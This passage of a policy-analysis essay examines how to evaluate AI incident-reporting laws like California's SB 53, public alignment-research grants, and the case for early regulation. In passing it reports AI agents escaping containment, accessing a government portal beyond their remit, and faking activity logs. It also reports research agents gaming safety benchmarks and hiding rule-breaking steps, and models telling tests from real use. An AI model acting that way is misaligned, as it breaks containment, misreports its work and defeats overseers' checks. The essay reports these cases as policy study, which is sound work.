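In the Medicare case, OpenAI took one to three months to discover its agent's access to the portal, and then 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government. A deadline of 72 hours after discovery would have required a much earlier report. Under a 15-day deadline, the report would have been late only if OpenAI had discovered the access before 26 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the time OpenAI took to discover the access, which was probably the longer delay.

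These comparisons are hypothetical, because the American deadlines concern reports to American states, and SB 53 would not normally cover access to a portal if nobody was injured. European law may have applied, but its scope is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the missing reports, and it wants officials to interpret the reporting duty in line with the rules' purpose.

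At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under California's law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The attack involved about 700 agents, but the law's tests of death, injury and catastrophic harm exclude a hack that only exposes data.

KQED attributes the gap partly to an exemption for safety evaluations, but the exemption covers only deception in tests designed to provoke it, whereas the attack began in a test of hacking ability. Independent investigators reported in late August that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that faking the logs was reportable deception, but would also have to show that it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

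A wider definition would probably have added little to what the public knew about this attack. Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI had identified the cause, and OpenAI followed within days, sooner than a 15-day deadline would have required. A wider definition would probably have revealed more about the RubyGems incident, which OpenAI did not report. Mandates add the most information about incidents that only the developer knows about, which are also the hardest for outsiders to count.

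Single cases like these can prove that a gap exists. The Hugging Face case shows that a serious attack can fall outside California's definition, and the Medicare portal case shows that a developer can take months to discover what its own agent did. An investigator with internal documents could also use process tracing to find out whether a legal deadline caused a particular report.

However, such cases can't show how common incidents are or whether a mandate prevents them. Suppose there are four known incidents a year on average, and the underlying rate doesn't change. If incidents occur independently, there is a 24 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer the next year. Legislators could easily mistake this chance drop for the effect of a new law.

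Known cases are also a biased sample, because some companies disclose more than others. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Meta disclosed an incident later. Counting disclosures in July would have made OpenAI and Anthropic look the most dangerous because they were the most open.

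Outside investigations can supply some of the missing detail, but the developer may control their scope. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's response was adequate. Readers can learn much of what the agents did from the report, but it is a poor basis for judging how quickly the company should have acted.

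### Learning, deterrence and public accountability

Whether a mandate has succeeded also depends on its purpose. Like Brookings, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) treats SB 53 as a source of evidence for later policies. The number of reports is a poor measure of this kind of learning, since reports add to the count even if nobody reads them. An evaluator could instead record what people changed because of each report, and how soon.

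In the Hugging Face case, for example, the agents escaped through a flaw in a service that fetched software packages. If one developer reports such a flaw, the useful measure is how many other developers check their own systems and fix the same problem within, say, a month. SB 53 may do badly on this measure because it lets the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention other developers.

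The state received no report on the attack under SB 53, but officials learned from the missing report that their definition was too narrow. The law therefore succeeded, in an unusual way, by its own standard of informing later policy. The details of the attack came from OpenAI and outside investigators, so an evaluator shouldn't credit the mandate with producing them.

To measure deterrence, an evaluator would instead need the number of harmful incidents relative to how much people use the models. If incidents rise from 10 to 15 while agents' working hours double, the incident rate falls by 25 per cent. The evaluator would still need independent records of the incidents and an estimate of how the rate would have changed without the mandate.

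SB 53 probably deters incidents only weakly. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, which is less than 0.2 per cent of its yearly revenue, because only developers with more than $500 million in revenue count as large. A company that reports promptly owes nothing for the incident itself. Breach laws put more pressure on companies because customers find out about the breach. This is one reason not to expect the 6.1 per cent fall in identity theft to carry over to confidential reports about AI.

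For public accountability, the relevant measures are how often and how quickly the public can learn which company and model were involved in an incident. California's yearly report will do little to help. It will be anonymous, so readers won't learn which models caused the incidents (Johnson 2025, CalMatters). Even compliance is hard to judge from outside. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

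The aims can also conflict. Suppose there are 100 incidents in a year. A confidential system might receive reports on 80 of them and name no companies, while a public one receives reports on 50 and names every company involved. The confidential system would probably be better for finding common technical faults, and the public one would give customers more information about which companies to trust. Comparing the number of reports would not show how well either system served these purposes, or which one left fewer people harmed.

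## Public funding for safety research: late, shared and uncertain results

Governments also pay for research that could prevent AI incidents. According to the ranking of policy types, the effects of this spending are the hardest to measure. Evaluators can count the researchers a programme pays for and the papers they write, but both numbers can be high even if the programme makes no AI system safer.

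### The main programmes

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The fund opened in July 2025 with about £15 million. By February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it had grown to £27 million and the institute had chosen the first 60 projects. Part of this money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other funders include Microsoft, Anthropic, several philanthropies, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

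A government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, promised a second round in summer 2026. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* has since described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The two sources also differ on whether the £27 million was available or already awarded. If the 60 projects received all of it, the average grant was £450,000.

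Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds risky research. It is building tools that let AI systems write software together with a mathematical proof that it is correct. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the agency revised the programme's aims in May 2026 to focus on these tools and on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones.

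In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute also tests models before release, so outside researchers may receive only part of the money.

The US National Science Foundation launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 with the charity Open Philanthropy. The programme planned to spend about $20 million on designing AI systems that are safe with a high level of confidence, and its last scheduled deadline for proposals was in January 2024. Canada set up an AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The EU funds work on trustworthy AI through Horizon Europe, its general research programme, so its spending on safety is hard to separate from its spending on other AI research.

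### What the funders check

The AI Security Institute pays its Alignment Project grantees monthly, after they report on agreed milestones. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute says that the fund's own team reviews a final report at the end of a project to see whether the grantee achieved the agreed outcomes. These checks can show whether a team did what it promised, but not what it would have done without the money.

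ARIA has introduced yearly programme evaluations to help it decide where to invest, according to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026). The results it reports against its yearly objectives are mostly outputs. For example, it launched funding calls for eight new programmes against a target of seven, and responded to 96 per cent of quarterly reports within 30 working days. A ministerial answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* states that the agency's performance will have a formal review after ten years of operations, which means around 2033.

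ARIA (2025) also sought a contractor to analyse a questionnaire and write six to eight case studies. The report was for internal use, but ARIA wanted text suited to its "story-telling purposes". Case studies can explain how a project succeeded, but a funder looking for good stories is unlikely to pick a representative sample.

Neither British programme seems to have a published impact evaluation, which is unsurprising so soon. But both have reasons to prepare for one. DSIT, the institute's parent department, has promised to build evaluation into its policies. UKRI, Britain's main research funder and a member of the Alignment Project's coalition, considers going beyond routine monitoring when an investment is unusually novel or could help it learn how to fund research better. The Alignment Project seems to meet both criteria.

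### From money to fewer failures

Money has to pass through several steps before it makes AI systems safer.

| Step | What evaluators can count | What they need to estimate an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Money pays researchers | Grants, hires, working hours | What the applicants would have done without the grant |
| Researchers produce findings | Papers, code, citations | The output of similar researchers without the grant |
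| Developers use the findings | Models trained with a new method | Whether developers would have found the method anyway |
| AI systems fail less often | Test results, incidents | Similar systems without the method |

Evaluators have fewer cases to study at each step from research to public use. If 60 projects produce 30 useful methods and developers adopt one in ten of those methods, an evaluator could study 60 research teams but only three methods that reached the public.

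### How much of the research is new

Additionality is the activity that public money causes beyond what would have happened anyway. A £20 million programme might pay for 100 researcher-years of safety work at £200,000 each. If charities or companies would otherwise have paid for 60 of those years, the programme added only 40, so each additional year cost £500,000.

The other £12 million was not necessarily wasted, because the charities may have spent the money they saved on different safety research. But some of the new work may have displaced other safety work. If 15 of the 40 additional years came from people who left other safety jobs that nobody then filled, the field gained only 25 years, at £800,000 each.

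An auditor can check the £20 million and the 100 years against contracts, but contracts don't show that 60 of those years would have happened anyway. The people who know most about that figure also have reasons to understate it. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the institute's *Grants*, so few applicants will disclose that a charity has already offered to pay.

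ARIA applies a similar test to whole programmes. In the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Nora Ammann writes that an ARIA programme should seek something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". ARIA planned to pay a single team to develop the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI, but cancelled the competition shortly before choosing a winner. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists the budget for that part as £18 million.

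In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he expected many of the capabilities to "come online soon by default". If he was right, the £18 million would mostly have bought what AI companies were about to build anyway. His forecast doesn't measure additionality, but evaluators can check it later by listing the capabilities the team would have worked on and recording when companies released them.

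The episode also shows how quickly the counterfactual can change. The grant looked essential when ARIA designed the programme, but it had come to look redundant before the work started.

### Applicants on either side of the funding line

Evaluators can estimate additionality by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) does this for applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2000. The NIH mostly funds the applications that reviewers score best until the money runs out. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent.

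Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that researchers who were turned down for an NIH grant often found money elsewhere and carried on. The result is therefore evidence that the grants led to little additional research, not that the research was worthless. Scores also didn't fully determine who got funded, because the NIH sometimes skipped a high-scoring application or funded a lower-scoring one. Jacob and Lefgren had to allow for this, much as evaluators of a training course allow for people who don't attend.

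*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found much larger effects among small firms that applied to the US Department of Energy for research grants. Officials ranked the firms in each competition, so Howell could compare those just above and just below the cut-off. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10 to 19 per cent, and also increased its patents and revenue. The effects were stronger for firms that had more trouble raising money.

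These results are compatible if grants matter most to applicants who have no other source of funding. The Alignment Project probably funds some applicants who have other sources and some who don't. One grantee is LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design. LawZero might well have found other money for this. Another grant went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who study how rules and incentives could help control AI. Without it, they might have worked on something unrelated to AI, in which case their grant added more safety research than LawZero's did, whether or not the research was better.

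The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 of those. The 41 shortlisted teams that missed out are a possible comparison group. By the earlier formula, a simple comparison of the two groups has a minimum detectable effect of

2.8σ√(1/60 + 1/41) ≈ 0.57σ.

That is much better than the 1.8σ for a trial with six firms per group, but much worse than the 0.11σ for the OpenResearch cash study. Comparing only teams near the funding line would be less precise, because it would leave out the strongest and weakest proposals.

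Two features of the selection process complicate the comparison. Each funder in the coalition could score proposals by its own criteria, so there may be no single ranking with a single cut-off. The institute also assigned every shortlisted team an expert to help improve its proposal over four weeks. The 41 unsuccessful teams therefore received part of the programme's help, so the comparison would measure the effect of the money but not of the advice.

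The institute could still learn a lot by asking the 41 teams each year whether they found other funding and what they worked on. Even a count of how many went ahead anyway would be better evidence of additionality than the applicants' promises.

This method would be much less useful for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. According to the funding notice, the agency expects to fund only a few projects through its open call and may fund none in a given cycle.

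### Drawing lots for grants

A funder can avoid most of these problems by choosing by lottery among proposals of similar quality. Bravo-Biosca (2019), in *Experimental Innovation Policy*, notes that some governments have used lotteries as a cheap way to choose among applicants when there were too many, which accidentally gave evaluators a control group.

One of his examples is a Dutch scheme that awarded 100 vouchers, worth €7,500 each, by lottery in 2004. About 1,000 small firms applied, and the winners could spend their vouchers on research at public institutes. Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg (2006) estimated that of every ten vouchers, eight paid for research the firm would not otherwise have commissioned, one paid for research it would have commissioned anyway, and one went unused. In the £20 million example, only four of every ten researcher-years were new.

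The Dutch lottery gave a clear result on whether vouchers lead firms to commission research, but this does not show whether the firms benefit from that research. The vouchers were also far smaller than a typical safety grant, so the result may not apply to such grants. A firm that would not spend €7,500 of its own money might still find €450,000 for a project it considered essential.

The AI Security Institute could have used a partial lottery. If it was confident about 40 of the 101 shortlisted proposals, it could have funded those and drawn lots among the other 61 for the remaining 20 grants. The minimum detectable effect would have been

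2.8σ√(1/20 + 1/41) ≈ 0.76σ.

This comparison would have been less precise than one between all 60 funded teams and all 41 unfunded ones, but its two groups would have differed only by chance. The result would have applied only to borderline proposals. It would have helped a government decide whether to expand the fund, since a bigger fund would pay for more proposals of this kind. It would have been of little help in deciding whether to close the fund, because the best 40 proposals would lose their money too.

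Funders seldom create such opportunities on purpose. Bravo-Biosca reports that researchers at the London School of Economics examined nearly 15,000 evaluations and evidence reviews of local economic policies and found that only 361, or 2.4 per cent, had a credible counterfactual and strong evidence about causes. This suggests that weak evidence often reflects how governments run their programmes, although these were not studies of research grants.

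He also gives the example of the British business ministry, which did plan ahead. It turned a $40 million scheme of business-advice vouchers for small firms into a set of randomised trials. When asked what would happen if the scheme didn't work, the official in charge replied that the ministry would have saved a lot of money.

The grant studies are evidence against the claim that allocational policies are the hardest to evaluate, at least when measuring how much research the money adds. A funder can also add more applicants to its sample in every round, whereas a regulator has to wait for more AI developers to appear.

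### Where spillovers defeat the comparison

Comparing applicants understates the effect of a grant if rejected teams use the methods that funded teams publish.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, reduced this problem by comparing research areas instead of applicants. The NIH consists of many institutes with separate budgets, and its funding rules sometimes give one area more money than another even though reviewers judged their applications equally good. The researchers used citations to link grants to scientific papers and those papers to companies' patents. They estimated that an extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.7 more patents.

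A large share of these patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so an evaluator who counted only patents for the intended disease would have missed them. Tracing citations can reveal such spillovers, but only when the later inventor cites the earlier paper. Several more steps are needed before a patent can improve patients' health.

Safety research leaves fewer traces, because a developer can read about a training method, use it in its next model and tell nobody. The Alignment Project may be able to find out more, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among its funders. It could ask them to list the outside research they used in each new model and estimate roughly when they would have developed the same thing themselves. Those estimates would be guesses, but probably better than an outsider's.

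Even a complete list would not show whether the research made AI systems safer. If every leading developer adopted a method within a few months, evaluators would have no comparable models without it to use as a baseline.

AI researchers can copy a model, train one copy with a new method, leave the other alone and test both. This lets them observe both potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), for what started as the same unit, which is impossible with a street or a patient. But the experiment measures the effect of the method, and an evaluator would still need to know whether the method would have existed without the grant.

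### Finding a measure of safety

Such an experiment also needs a measure of safety, for which paper and citation counts are weak proxies. Researchers may cite a paper because it is easy to build on or because they think it is wrong, and a developer may adopt a method that hardly anybody cites.

Safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how a model behaves, are a less direct measure of safety progress than they appear. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with a combined measure of their general capability, and found that the two were often strongly correlated. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress in safety.

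The same problem would affect an evaluation of a research programme. Suppose the leading models score 60 on a test of truthfulness when a programme begins and 85 when it ends five years later. If greater capability would have raised the score by 22 points without any new safety research, the research can account for at most about 3 points of the gain. If the 22-point estimate is off by 3 points, that maximum could be about zero or about 6 points.

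Researchers have since designed tests that separate honesty from accuracy more carefully. MASK, which Ren and others introduced in 2025, checks whether a model contradicts what it appears to believe when it is pressured to lie, so a wrong answer given out of ignorance doesn't count as dishonest. In their results, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used tests like this to score new training methods. They studied ten failures, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time. The procedure had five main steps:

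1. The agents read earlier research and propose a training method.
2. A monitoring program checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
3. The agents use the method to train a small, openly available model for about half an hour on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five safety tests and checks that its general ability has not fallen significantly.
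5. The agents see the score and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before).

If a model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the maximum is 1, the method has closed half of the gap (0.3/0.6). The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test. With shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, it is the cube root of 0.08, or about 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. A method that leaves the score on at least one test unchanged gets zero overall, so agents can't succeed by raising only the score on the easiest test.

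For each failure, Chen and colleagues withheld one further test from the agents. The highest-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on this hidden test for all ten failures. The best methods mostly reduced the failures in simulated conversations too, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that the agents developed against only one test did not generalise in this way, so a funder that judged research by a single benchmark could easily reward the wrong work.

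Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, and for three of them no human idea that passed the check on general ability scored above zero. But the humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to revise it, while the agents could learn from their earlier attempts.

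The agents' best score is also the highest of about 150, so it overstates how good the method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison between humans and machines. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the company's model also checked the agents' code, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

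### Could these scores judge a grant programme?

A funder could use a similar procedure for grants meant to produce training methods. Before choosing the winners, it would name the failures the methods should reduce and set aside hidden tests for those failures. Two years later, it would collect methods from both funded and rejected applicants, apply each to the same model with the same amount of computing, and compare the scores. Using one model would prevent general progress in AI from distorting the comparison, and the funder could compare the methods without waiting for a real disaster.

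The check on general ability disqualifies methods that make a model less capable, but not methods that could raise its safety scores just by making it more capable. Such gains are probably small after half an hour of training a small model, but they could be larger in a two-year project, so the funder should measure capability gains as well as losses.

Grantees would also have a reason to tailor their work to the tests. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 AI agent runs they monitored. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data to imitate a test, and some hid steps that broke the rules. Human teams whose next grant depended on a score might be tempted to do the same.

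The larger problem is that many grants don't produce anything this procedure could score. The Alignment Project's economists are trying to design rules and incentives for AI systems. Another of its teams, at Stanford, wants to make training results easier to predict. A programme that funded only projects with a benchmark score would exclude both and create the same issue bias as a preference for policies that suit randomised trials.

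The most important safety questions may also have no reliable test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can safely put a very capable AI system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as the system's honesty in tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from these. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement about this is systematically flawed.

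Staff at the AI Security Institute, which reviews the final reports of Alignment Project grantees, have written a paper about research by AI agents. They compare the people who will oversee such agents to "a funding body evaluating the outputs from a research grant", and worry that training agents to satisfy human reviewers will leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. As grantees hand more of their work to AI, grant reviewers will face this problem too.

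Bowkis and colleagues also warn against treating related findings as independent. Suppose three projects conclude that a method is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. If they all rely on the same test, and that test has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 10. A funder that treated the three results as independent in the second case would overestimate how much it had learned.

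Benchmark scores are therefore a reasonable way to judge grants for reducing failures that people already know how to test for, but these may also be the grants that add the least to what would have happened anyway. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. Running the AI model cost about $4 per agent per hour, or roughly $130 for five agents working in parallel, not counting the training chips or the work of preparing the tests. A government that pays for two years of research gains very little from the grant if agents could find an equally good method in a day.

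Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results either. On this evidence, a grant to develop a good test for a failure nobody can yet measure would probably add more than a grant to improve scores on an existing test. But the grant for a new test would be harder to evaluate, because there would be no earlier test to compare the new one with.

### When most projects fail

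Averages are a poor guide when a few projects produce most of the value. Frontier Economics' *R&D Moonshot* quotes the expectation behind ARIA that most of its programmes may fail but the successful ones will have a profound effect.

Suppose a funder supports 60 projects, each with a 2 per cent chance of a breakthrough. The chance that none of them succeeds is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent. If a better way of choosing projects doubled each one's chance to 4 per cent, the chance of no breakthrough would still be about 9 per cent. A round without a breakthrough is therefore only weak evidence that the funder chose badly. One breakthrough would not show that it chose well, because the worse method would still produce at least one about 70 per cent of the time.

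ARIA adds money to promising projects and stops those that are going badly. This is sensible, but it makes the agency's record harder to interpret, because the projects that run to completion are a favourable sample. Reviewers in 2033 will need records of the projects ARIA cancelled and the applicants it rejected, as well as records of its successful projects.

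## Whether AI policies should wait for measured effects

The British government can wait until about 2033 to review ARIA, because the agency's research goes ahead in the meantime. Legislators considering a new AI rule have less freedom to wait, because they would go without the rule until the evidence arrived. Some people want such rules to meet a high standard of evidence before they pass. Others reply that a high standard would delay useful rules, including those that would produce the evidence.

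The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The previous edition warned only that early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary, while the 2026 edition also emphasizes that they may be hard to remove.

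Waiting doesn't always improve the evidence, and a government that waits a year for better test results may get worse ones. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes safety tests before release less reliable.

It is easy to confuse the question of whether AI is dangerous with the question of whether a particular rule makes it less so. A council can be certain that burglary is common without knowing whether alley gates prevent it. Most of the argument about evidence in AI policy concerns the danger, but legislators need an answer to both questions.

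### Rules that produce evidence

In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on the safety of large AI models, and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote in response, argues that policy should rest on evidence, and that evidence should include historical comparisons, simulations and attempts to make a model misbehave as well as observed harm. It gives the example of a nuclear weapon, which we can predict would do extensive damage without seeing one explode.

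They also want policy to produce evidence, by requiring companies to publish more about their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers and outside testers, and collecting reports of harm. They recommend that legislators make it easy to change both the thresholds and the quantities they measure. This is sensible, given how quickly training methods have undermined the compute thresholds. But simulating what a dangerous model might do doesn't show whether a reporting duty or a safety plan would prevent the danger.

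Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, are more worried about delay. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason not to delay process regulation, because governments find out what the risks are through rules about registration, risk assessment and incident reports.

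Part of their case is that companies control much of the existing evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms against writing down dangers because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. A legal duty to document risks would reduce that incentive to keep quiet.

A clean record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Even if every flight had a 10 per cent chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for evidence, although an argument can be sound even when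 the person making it stands to gain.

They list 15 process measures that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which risks matter. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one. They answer the objection that such rules are burdensome by noting that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. They also address the objection that process rules lead to stricter ones, arguing that this would happen only if the resulting information persuaded policymakers.

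Their claim that the downsides are negligible is too strong. New York City's law on hiring algorithms is process regulation, and the audits it produced could not show whether hiring had become fairer. A process rule produces useful evidence only if someone has decided beforehand what to compare the documents with. Most of the 15 measures would reveal more about AI systems and their developers, but few would show whether the measures had any effect.

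The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers imply. Both support disclosure, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, similarly recommends that governments set up reporting that generates evidence. The groups' disagreement about substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models, is harder to resolve.

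### Costs that outlast the reason for a rule

Opponents of SB 1047 often said that its dangers were speculative. Casper and colleagues quote a letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress found little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. They also quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

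A better argument for caution is that a poorly designed rule can do lasting damage, even if the danger it addresses is real. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways this can happen. A rule can protect large companies from smaller competitors, drive work to countries with weaker rules, and write early assumptions about a technology into law. For example, a safety report that costs $2 million takes 10 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 million a year, but only 0.1 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $2 billion. The large company may then want to keep the rule, even if it opposed it at first.

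Carvão and colleagues connect this with the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can still change its course but don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is so widespread that changing it is expensive. Bommasani and colleagues argue for thinking about safety early, citing the early internet, whose first design choices proved hard to undo. But early rules can also be hard to undo, so the same history is a reason to be careful about them. Which consideration matters more depends on whether an unsafe technology or a bad rule would be harder to reverse.

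Two recent cases weaken the fear that every early AI rule will be permanent, but they also show that a rule can disappear before anyone has had time to measure its effects. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before the main duties were due to start on 30 June. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 federal memorandum that required agencies to notify people affected by their AI systems and let them opt out. The memorandum's replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements.

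### When waiting pays

The value of waiting can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose a rule has an even chance of producing a benefit of 10 or a net loss of 6, in any unit that counts both safety and cost. If the government enacts it now and keeps it, the average result is

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2.

If the government could first find out for certain which case it was in, it would enact the good rule and drop the bad one. The average would then be

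0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 3, and waiting for it pays only if the delay costs less than 3.

The loss from waiting depends on when the benefits would have come. If they are spread evenly over ten years, each year of waiting loses a tenth of their total value of 5, or 0.5, and the government could wait up to six years. If 70 per cent of the value comes in the first year, because the rule deals with a danger that is about to appear, waiting one year loses 3.5 and the government should act at once.

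Real studies are less informative than perfect knowledge. With a study that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever case is true, the government would enact the rule after a favourable result and expect

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8.

A favourable result comes half the time, so the plan is worth 3.4, only 1.4 more than acting immediately. A study that is right less than 62.5 per cent of the time is worth nothing here, because the rule would do more good than harm on average even after an unfavourable result. Many studies of a dozen AI developers could be that unreliable.

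The same example can be adapted to the case Casper and colleagues have in mind, where the worst a process rule can do is create some useless paperwork, a loss of 1 instead of 6. Acting now is then worth 4.5 on average and perfect knowledge adds only 0.5, so almost any delay would lose more than it gains. People who fear lasting harm are in effect assuming a loss much larger than 6.

This assumes that the government can learn a rule's effect without adopting it. Sometimes it can, by running a trial or watching another country. But California can't learn much about its own rule from developers that the rule doesn't yet bind, and many AI companies change their models for the whole world at once. If the effects appear only after a rule is in force, the government learns nothing by waiting, and the value stays at 2, minus any loss from the delay.

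In that situation the government may do better to enact the rule and repeal it if it turns out badly. Suppose the effects are spread evenly over ten years, and one year is enough to learn whether the rule is good or bad. A bad rule then does 0.6 units of harm before repeal.

| Choice | If the rule is good | If the rule is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act and keep the rule | 10 | −6 | 2 |
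| Know first, with no cost of delay | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Act, then repeal a bad rule after a year | 10 | −0.6 | 4.7 |

Trying the rule can make sense even when it looks harmful on average. Suppose keeping it for good is equally likely to be worth +6 or −10, for an expected value of −2. If a one-year trial would show which is true, and repealing a harmful rule after that year would limit the loss to 1, the trial has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

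This is the best case for acting early, and it depends on two conditions that often fail. The first is that legislators repeal bad rules and that repeal undoes the damage. If they repeal a bad rule only half the time, the average falls from 4.7 to 3.35. If they always repeal it, but 4 of the 6 units of damage occur in the first year because companies leave and don't come back, the average falls to 3. The second condition is that one year is enough to tell a good rule from a bad one. If the evaluation is no more accurate than a coin toss and the government follows it anyway, the average is only 1.1, which is worse than if the government had ignored the evaluation and kept the rule.

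### Scores, simulations and benchmarks

Because measured effects are scarce, researchers have started to build tools that analyse AI policies without them. The most common kind examines the text of a proposal.

Carvão and colleagues score laws and bills on safety, national security, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. Each subject has a list of weighted items. For safety, testing requirements count for 25 per cent and whistleblower protection for 10 per cent. Their software splits a text into overlapping 200-word passages, uses a language model to compare each passage's meaning with each item's description, and keeps the best match. The EU AI Act scores about 61 out of 100 for safety and 53 for national security.

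These scores measure how much a text is about a subject. The software can't distinguish passages that promote something from passages that restrict it or grant an exemption from it, so a law that excused developers from safety testing could score highly on testing. The scores may also fail to separate similar subjects. The 20 policies that the researchers had chosen as models of safety policy averaged 53.3 for safety but 54.7 for national security. Carvão and colleagues interpret this as real overlap, because protecting AI systems from hackers serves both aims.

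They checked the tool against commercial chatbots and against the subject labels in AGORA, a Georgetown University database from which they took 883 documents. They did not compare the scores with what any law achieved, and they state that the tool does not judge effectiveness. Some of the experts they interviewed warned that results depend on funding and enforcement, which a bill's wording reveals only in part.

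Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, go a step further and try to estimate whether a policy would help. They study political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news, with three short stories about each harm set about five years in the future. The procedure works as follows:

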